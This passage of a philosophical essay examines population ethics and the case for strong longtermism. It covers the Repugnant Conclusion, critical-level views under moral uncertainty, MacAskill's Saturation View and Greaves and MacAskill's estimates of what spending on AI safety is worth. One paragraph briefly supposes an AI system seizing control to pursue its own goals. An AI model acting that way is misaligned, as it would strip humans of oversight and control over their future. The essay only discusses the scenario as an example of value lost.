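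Plant worries that MacAskill's mention of the statement in his book could suggest a grudging consensus in favour of the total view. The statement doesn't support that reading. Zuber and colleagues even allow that Parfit might never have agreed with their three points.

### MacAskill's inclination to accept it

MacAskill goes further than the statement, saying in *What We Owe the Future* that he inclines towards accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, objects that MacAskill's only reason is that the premises are "close to indisputable", when the argument is a paradox precisely because the premises and the denial of the conclusion both seem so.

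Hyde is right that the plausibility of the premises alone cannot settle the matter. A better defence compares what we lose by giving up each claim. *Population Ethics*, a textbook chapter that MacAskill wrote with Richard Yetter Chappell and Darius Meissner, lists three replies open to a defender of the total view: explaining away the intuition, accepting the conclusion despite it, and attacking the alternatives. The impossibility theorems strengthen the third reply, because they show that the problem arises from more than one set of premises. Still, someone can reasonably side with Parfit if they are less sure that equality always improves a world than that Z is worse than A.

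Hyde also calls MacAskill's claim that a civilisation twice as large is twice as good an applied version of the Repugnant Conclusion. This criticism is weaker, because people find it repugnant to trade quality of life for numbers, and doubling the number of people at a given level of welfare doesn't lower anyone's quality of life.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2022), suggests that creating people with positive but below-average lives is neutral or slightly bad. He would drop this view if it also led to a terrible conclusion, and he would rather reject the first attractive step of an argument than follow a series of them to a bad conclusion. Both versions of his suggestion have problems. If the extra lives are neutral, A+ is still better than A, because ten billion people gain. If they are slightly bad, adding enough of them is worse than adding one life of torment, which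 is the Sadistic Conclusion again.

Refusing the first step is sensible if you expect to be pushed all the way to Z, but that doesn't show whether A+ is better than A when Z isn't an option. As Parfit argued in 2017, how good an outcome is does not depend on which outcomes we can bring about.

### A low but positive critical level

MacAskill is not certain of the total view, and he thinks we should take moral uncertainty into account when we act, so he adopts what he calls a "low but positive critical level". His method comes from Greaves and Ord's *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*. They treat uncertainty between axiologies like uncertainty about facts, weighting the value each theory assigns to an option by one's credence, or degree of belief, in that theory.

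Suppose someone has 70 per cent credence in the total view and 30 per cent in a critical level of 10 (MacAskill does not give these figures). If both theories use the same scale, the expected value of adding a life at level w is

0.7w + 0.3(w − 10) = w − 3

This person should act as if the critical level were 3, although neither theory sets it there. Applied to the three populations, with values in billions, the method gives:

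| Outcome | Total view | Critical level of 10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 900 | 970 |
| A+ | 2,010 | −8,090 | −1,020 |
| Z | 2,020 | −8,080 | −1,010 |

So someone can think that Z is probably better than A and still rank A above Z when choosing between them. The same ranking puts A above A+, which contradicts the addition premise. Any positive critical level has this result if enough of the added people have wellbeing below it. MacAskill's two positions are consistent, because one is about what is probably true and the other is about how to act under uncertainty. But in practice he gives up a premise he calls close to indisputable.

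A weaker form of the Repugnant Conclusion also follows. A life at level 3.1 has an expected value of 0.1, so just over 9,700 billion such lives are better than A. Whether this is easier to accept depends on how much better a life at 3.1 is than one barely above zero.

The Sadistic Conclusion also follows. Adding 100 people at level 1 has an expected value of 100 × (1 − 3) = −200, while adding ten people at −10 has one of 10 × (−10 − 3) = −130. The method therefore favours adding the ten miserable people, although the person using it is 70 per cent confident that this is the worse option. Adding the 100 people is better by 200 on the total view but worse by 700 on the critical-level view, and a 30 per cent chance of the larger loss outweighs a 70 per cent chance of the smaller gain. A defender can call this ordinary hedging, but that explanation doesn't make the result much easier to believe.

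### Can one scale fit every theory?

The calculation assumes that a unit of value is the same size on both theories. Multiplying all the values in a theory by ten leaves its ranking of outcomes unchanged but gives that theory more weight in the mixture. The combined critical level rises from 3 to about 8.1 if the critical-level view's values are multiplied by ten, and falls to about 0.4 if they are divided by ten.

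These two theories agree about every choice that leaves the population unchanged, so the natural answer is to count one extra point of welfare for an existing person equally on both. The average view is harder to compare with them, because a one-point benefit to one person raises the average by a tenth of a point in a population of ten but by only a ten-billionth in a population of ten billion. Its scale can therefore match theirs at one population size but not at others. Theories on which an added life is incomparable with no life, such as the version of neutrality that Steele describes, provide no number to put into the calculation.

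Greaves and Ord show that, as the number of lives at stake grows, their method increasingly favours the options that rank highest on total and critical-level views, even for someone with low credence in those views. Adding people at welfare level 50 to a population at 100 can never lower the average by more than 50 points, but each added person raises the total by 50. At any fixed exchange rate between average and total welfare, the total view therefore determines the result once the numbers are large enough. Critics can fairly complain that a theory should not prevail merely because it assigns bigger numbers. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) has a chapter on comparisons between theories and another on fanaticism and incomparability.

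### MacAskill's own candidate for Theory X

In April 2026 MacAskill published *The Saturation View* (Forethought), a draft of a new axiology that might let him reject the Repugnant Conclusion after all. He is developing it with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, and in replies to comments on the draft he mentions an academic paper in preparation. He still finds the arguments for the total view "fairly strong", but lists several implications that he finds very hard to accept. One is the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which in this case means that world A is worse than a world with ten billion people at welfare level −100 and 2,001 billion at level 1.

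The new view starts from the idea that variety is valuable in itself. The value of an experience depends on how good it is and on how many similar experiences exist, so near-copies add less and less. In a simplified model, MacAskill divides all possible experiences into nine types, each a cell on a grid. A cell that receives welfare x has a value of x/(x + 1), which is 0.5 when x is 1, 0.75 when x is 3, and never reaches 1. Excellent experiences also contribute to neighbouring cells, so a varied world of them can approach a value of 9. Barely positive experiences contribute only to the middle cell, so a world with nothing else has a value below 1, however many people it contains.

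This blocks the step from A+ to Z. MacAskill now accepts the addition and equality premises only for worlds with the same types of experience, and Z has none of the excellent types. His answer is close to Parfit's in 2016, since both deny that an equal world is better if the best things in life have been lost. But Parfit thought no numerical scale could represent such a view, whereas MacAskill gives every world a number.

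MacAskill's argument relies heavily on the assumption that barely positive experiences cover only a small part of the grid. He defends this partly by appealing to the intuition that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant, which will not persuade anyone who doubts that intuition. He also argues that some experiences, such as creative insight, have no barely positive form. This is plausible for single experiences but not for whole lives, because a life with great joys and almost equally great suffering can be barely worth living overall. Parfit called a world of such lives "Roller-Coaster Z" and set it aside. MacAskill leans towards counting experiences rather than lives, and so accepts that a large enough world of such lives could be better than A. He does not find this version repugnant, and is commissioning research on whether other people do.

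MacAskill thinks very bad worlds pose the strongest objection to his view. If suffering saturates in the same way as happiness, then adding more suffering of a similar kind to a world that already contains enough of it makes almost no difference. Adding a vast amount of suffering and one barely positive life could even be better than adding nothing. Parfit rejected views with diminishing value for this reason, insisting that the badness of more suffering never declines. MacAskill could let suffering add up without limit while happiness saturates, but then enough barely negative lives would outweigh any amount of bliss.

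## How much weight future populations get in the case for strong longtermism

Some of the results that Greaves and MacAskill calculate on the total view depend on it more than others. Their case for preventing extinction depends heavily on population ethics, much more than their case for improving a future that will contain people anyway.

### The axiological claim

Their main thesis, *axiological strong longtermism*, concerns the value of options rather than anyone's duties. It makes two claims about the most important decisions people face today:

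- Every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future.
- Every option that is near-best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

The good an option does is its expected improvement on simply wasting the money or time, given the evidence available when someone chooses.

Greaves and MacAskill derive both claims from what they call the *benefit ratio*. They argue that the best far-future benefit available without net harm to the near future is many times the best near-future benefit. Suppose the first is 10 units and the second is 1. The best option overall is then worth at least 10 units, so any option within 10 per cent of the best is worth at least 9. At most 1 of those units can come from the near future, so at least 8 must come from the far future. If we leave out options that do net harm in the near future, that is at least 80 per cent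 of the best available far-future benefit.

So the argument needs only one option with a large enough far-future benefit. It doesn't matter if the effects of most actions fade away.

In 2019 Greaves and MacAskill defended strong longtermism for "a wide class of decision situations", but by 2021 they had narrowed it to choices about spending and careers. Greaves and Tarsney quote the same short definition from a 2023 text of the chapter that appeared in 2025. The estimates of future lives and the cost-effectiveness figures below come from the 2021 version.

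### Lives per $100

Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number of future lives. The lowest is 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion, which is close to MacAskill's eighty trillion. They reach it by assuming ten billion lives in each of the next ten thousand centuries and giving no credence to space settlement or conscious digital minds. The middle estimate is 10¹⁸. A one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system would justify it, because that scenario contains 10²⁷ lives. They consider their main estimate, 10²⁴, cautious because a 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would by itself add 10³² lives to the expected number.

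Scenarios with very large populations dominate these averages. If an estimate starts at 10¹⁴ future people, a 50 per cent chance that there will be none only halves it, while a 1 per cent chance that there will be 10¹⁸ multiplies it by about a hundred. Greaves and MacAskill include the lower estimates because they don't want their case to rest entirely on tiny credences in speculative futures.

Their near-term benchmark is the distribution of bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with the expected number of future lives that $100 would add, or the equivalent in value, if society spent it on reducing various risks:

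| Spending | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey, 1996–2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the lowest estimate, AI is the only option still open to funding that does better than bednets. The asteroid survey did twice as well as bednets, but it has already found most of the large objects it was designed to find. Pandemic spending does slightly worse than bednets, but that result is fragile because the calculation uses the very high cost ($250 billion) of a broad programme to strengthen healthcare, which was not designed to prevent extinction. Still, the benefit ratio requires an option many times better than bednets, and only AI comes close on this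 estimate.

The AI row rests on two assumptions from 2021. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1 per cent over the coming century, and assumed that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. Together, these assumptions imply that $1 billion would reduce the risk by one in 100,000, and $100 by one in a trillion. The first assumption was cautious by the standards of the time, since the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers was 5 per cent. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledged that they had no hard quantitative evidence for the second. They also called neglect crucial to their argument. At the time, only one major foundation made AI risk a key focus, and it spent less than $30 million a year on it.

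Both inputs now need revising. MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, a companion to his 2025 essays *Better Futures*, reports that AI safety has received "a lot more attention and investment" in the last few years. If returns diminish, as Greaves and MacAskill expect, another $1 billion will achieve less than it would have in 2021, so the assumption about what that sum can achieve looks less secure. But MacAskill's range of reasonable estimates for the probability of existential catastrophe this century, from all causes, is 1 to 35 per cent, so the 0.1 per cent figure looks low by his present standards.

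The AI figure would have to fall by a factor of 4,000 to match bednets on the lowest estimate, which leaves plenty of room for error. But Greaves and MacAskill give an example of credences that would lower it by more than that. Someone who put the risk at 0.001 per cent, and thought $1 billion would remove only 0.001 per cent of it, would conclude that $100 saves the equivalent of 0.001 lives. They think it unreasonable to be so pessimistic about everything at once, but admit that this is contentious. They count these numbers among the weakest points of their case, along with cluelessness about long-run effects and the weight they give to tiny probabilities. The last two problems would arise on any population axiology.

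### What survival is worth

The asteroid and pandemic figures treat an extra future life as equal in value to a life saved today. Suppose instead that the critical-level view is true. If N people live in the future at an average welfare level of w, and the critical level is c, the value of humanity's survival is

N(w − c)

Let N be 10¹⁴ and w be 10. On the total view c is 0, so survival is worth 10¹⁵. It is worth 70 per cent of that if c is 3, the critical level that came from mixing 70 per cent credence in the total view with 30 per cent in a level of 10. If c is 10, survival has no value. If c is 12, survival is worth −2 × 10¹⁴, so extinction would be better, ignoring the harm to people already alive.

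A low critical level reduces the benefit of preventing extinction by about 30 per cent and leaves the benefit of bednets unchanged, because a child whom a bednet saves exists either way. This hardly affects the argument, because the margins in favour of preventing extinction are several thousand to one. But if the critical level is above the average welfare of future people, adding those people has negative value overall, and a larger future population makes the total worse.

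MacAskill concedes that the length of the future would matter much less if neutrality were true. In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", he and Greaves similarly accept that reducing extinction risk may beat the best near-term options only on controversial population axiologies. On person-affecting views, they write, premature extinction is in itself "at worst neutral", because nobody exists who is worse off for it.

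### Improving a future that will be populated anyway

They therefore put more weight on a kind of benefit that doesn't depend on adding people. If the same N people-places in the future go from an average welfare of w to w + d, the gain is

N(w + d − c) − N(w − c) = Nd

When a change improves future lives without affecting how many people live, the critical level cancels out of the comparison. The average view and Parfit's principle Q also count the change as an improvement. This holds even if future lives are bad on the whole, since making them less bad is still a gain.

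Greaves and MacAskill's main example is AI. In one scenario, an AI system far more capable than humans takes control and pursues its own goals. In another, an authoritarian leader uses such systems to suppress all opposition, then hands power to a successor that will preserve his ideology indefinitely. Either regime might settle space and last as long as civilisation does. They conclude that improving the outcome, given a large population of roughly fixed size, is good on any plausible theory of population ethics.

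Much depends on which views count as "plausible". In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill set aside views on which outcomes are incomparable whenever they contain different people. That seems fair, because such views cannot explain why Depletion is worse than Conservation. But in the same footnote they also dismiss views on which outcomes with different numbers of people are incomparable, and they leave out views with a range of critical levels. These views are close to the version of neutrality that MacAskill's migraine argument does not refute. They are a problem for the case for strong longtermism because any two futures are unlikely to contain exactly the same number of people.

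To illustrate the problem, suppose ten people live at level 10 in a bad future and eleven people live at level 11 in a good one. According to neutrality, adding one person at level 22 would not improve the bad future. But the enlarged bad future would have as many people as the good one and a higher total, 122 against 121, so it is better than the good future if we compare populations of equal size by their totals. If the good future were better than the original bad one, the enlarged bad future would be too, which contradicts neutrality. So the good future cannot be better than the original bad one, even though everyone in it has a better life than anyone in the original bad one.

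A more limited neutrality avoids this result when the numbers are close. Suppose one outcome is better than another only if it is better at every critical level from 0 to 12. Raising average welfare from 10 to 11 is then an improvement if the two populations differ in size by less than a tenth. The robustness claim holds for this view, but it fails if neutrality has no upper limit. Greaves and MacAskill could reply that a theory with such implications is implausible, but that would be an argument against neutrality, and someone who already accepts neutrality has no reason to find their conclusion robust.

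In "Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives", a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, Steele argues that neutrality deprives longtermists of part of their argument but does not protect the present either. Neutrality is greedy, in that enough extra good lives would prevent an outcome from counting as worse, however badly present people fare. Critics who adopt neutrality to protect the present therefore cannot always say that sacrificing it would make things worse. Steele thinks the dispute should focus on whether our ordinary choices really have such large effects on the future. Wilkinson takes a similar line in *How to neglect the long term*, using a series of impossibility results to argue that rejecting longtermism regardless of the facts has severe theoretical drawbacks.

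A further difficulty with the AI figures is that not every AI catastrophe would leave a population behind. Greaves and MacAskill think that the subjects of an AI-run civilisation might be almost entirely digital and would plausibly have moral status. If these digital beings had no experiences, a takeover that killed everyone would be equivalent to extinction, and its badness would again be N(w − c). The robust argument can therefore support only some of the 100 lives per $100. Even a small share might be enough. If one in forty of the prevented catastrophes would have left a large population with welfare, that share would be 2.5 lives per $100, a hundred times the benchmark.

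This still assumes that each catastrophe is as bad as extinction would be on the total view. For a population at welfare level 10, that means average welfare falls to zero or below. A permanently worse regime might reduce welfare by much less. Suppose all the catastrophes were of this kind. On the lowest estimate, AI safety spending would still be as cost-effective as bednets if the loss were 1/4,000 as large as extinction, or 0.0025 of a point for each future person. It would be ten times as cost-effective if the loss were 1/400 as large, or 0.025 of a point. So objections about population ethics and the severity of the catastrophe are unlikely to defeat the AI argument by themselves. The assumption that present spending can change which regime lasts is more open to doubt.

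### Quality and survival in *Better Futures*

The 2021 paper uses quality mainly to protect the argument from disputes about population size. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill argues that quality deserves at least comparable priority for its own sake. The expected value of the future is approximately

S × F

where S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is the expected value of the future if we do. He measures F as a share of the best future that is feasible.

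In his example, S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. Raising F by one point adds 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008, which is eight times as much. MacAskill prefers to compare equal proportional cuts in each problem. Removing 1 per cent of the shortfall in F does 36 times as much good as removing 1 per cent of the risk to survival. The ratio is larger on this measure because the shortfall in F is 90 percentage points, while the risk to survival is 20.

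He adds that a world we have just saved may not be a very good one. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, F is 19 per cent and the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent. If it is badly run, F is 1 per cent and the risk is 38 per cent. The average F is 10 per cent. But if our efforts prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that we are in the badly run world, and the expected F drops to 1.9 per cent, which makes saving the world worth only about a fifth of what it first appeared.

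We cannot tell from these arguments about scale how much good another dollar would do. MacAskill thinks the case for working on quality is most likely to fail on tractability. Many of the obvious measures, such as rights for AI systems or rules for the use of space, need international agreement, whereas a single company or country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. Work on quality may also take years to have any effect.

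A critical level of 3 would favour work on quality even more, since it reduces the value of survival without changing the value of gains to a fixed population. But raising F can also mean adding people, because on the total view, filling more of space with happy people brings the future closer to the best feasible one. Work on quality therefore avoids the dispute about added lives only when it makes lives better without adding more of them. MacAskill's model assumes that F is positive. If the critical level exceeded average welfare, F would be negative and raising S would do harm.

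### From better outcomes to duties

*Deontic strong longtermism* is the claim that, in the same important decisions, people ought to choose options that are near-best for the far future and that do much more good there than in the near future. Someone who rejects consequentialism can accept the axiological thesis and deny this one. Greaves and MacAskill try to close the gap with an argument from high stakes:

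1. When a great deal of value is at stake, no serious moral constraints stand in the way and the personal sacrifices are comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option.
2. The most important decisions people face today are like this.
3. So in those decisions, one ought to choose a near-best option.

The first premise allows absolute prohibitions, such as one on torture. Greaves and MacAskill support the premise by pointing out that people in wartime lose many of their ordinary freedoms to look after themselves. If the argument's conclusion is true, the axiological thesis implies the deontic one.

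Mogensen, responding to the 2019 version, argues that high stakes do not always have this effect. He uses T. M. Scanlon's case of Jones, who is trapped in a television station's transmitter room and receiving painful shocks. Rescuing him would mean interrupting a World Cup match for everyone watching. Many people think we ought to save Jones however large the audience is, even though the total enjoyment at stake grows without limit as the audience grows.

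Mogensen argues that letting Jones suffer, rather than saving him, has the better outcome if enough people are watching the match. Relieving slightly milder pain in many more people would be better than relieving Jones's pain, and relieving something slightly milder still in even more people would be better again. The series continues down to the inconvenience of missing a match. Since "better than" is transitive, sparing enough people that inconvenience is better than relieving Jones's pain. Parfit would resist this argument, because he thought neighbouring steps in such series were only imprecisely comparable. If Mogensen is right about the outcomes, Jones's case also counts against the 2021 version of the first premise, because saving him violates no constraint and serves no interest of the rescuer.

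The case bears on longtermism because, although the lives of future people are not trivial, a chance of a good life can be. On the 2021 figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety gives future people a one-in-100,000 chance of avoiding a catastrophe, while spending it on bednets would save 250,000 people. Greaves and MacAskill answer that tiny expected benefits to each person can still create duties, as when a Briton in the Second World War decided whether to fight. They concede that their examples do not involve giving up the chance to save many identified people.

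A separate objection is that the value of an outcome may not outweigh other moral considerations in non-identity cases, where our choice determines who will exist. This objection applies especially to the argument about improving a populated future, because the N people under a tyranny would not be the same N people as under a free society. That argument avoids most disputes about how many people there should be, but it depends on whether we have strong duties in non-identity cases.

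Greaves and MacAskill reply that governments clearly ought to take significant action on climate change. Nearly all the expected damage will affect people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change which people are born. If effects on such people created no duties, concern for future welfare would not oblige society to act, a conclusion Greaves and MacAskill consider plainly wrong.

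The reply is convincing against someone who thinks such reasons have no force. But the first premise also requires the reasons to grow with the value at stake until they outweigh competing reasons. If a society owed its successors, whoever they turn out to be, up to 3 per cent of its income, this duty could require serious action on climate change, yet it would be the same whether 10¹⁴ or 10²⁴ people were to come. A completely fixed duty is hard to believe, since most people think that worse warming would justify larger sacrifices. But a duty can grow over the range of harms that climate policy addresses and then level off. Mogensen argues that a plausible view of non-identity cases would make the axiological thesis true and the deontic one false, even with astronomical value at stake.

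A donor with a fixed charitable budget gives up nothing personally by choosing AI safety over bednets, so the usual complaint that morality demands too much does not apply. The stakes argument succeeds only if the reasons to improve the lives of whoever comes later outweigh the competing claim of the children who will die of malaria. The climate example does not involve that choice.
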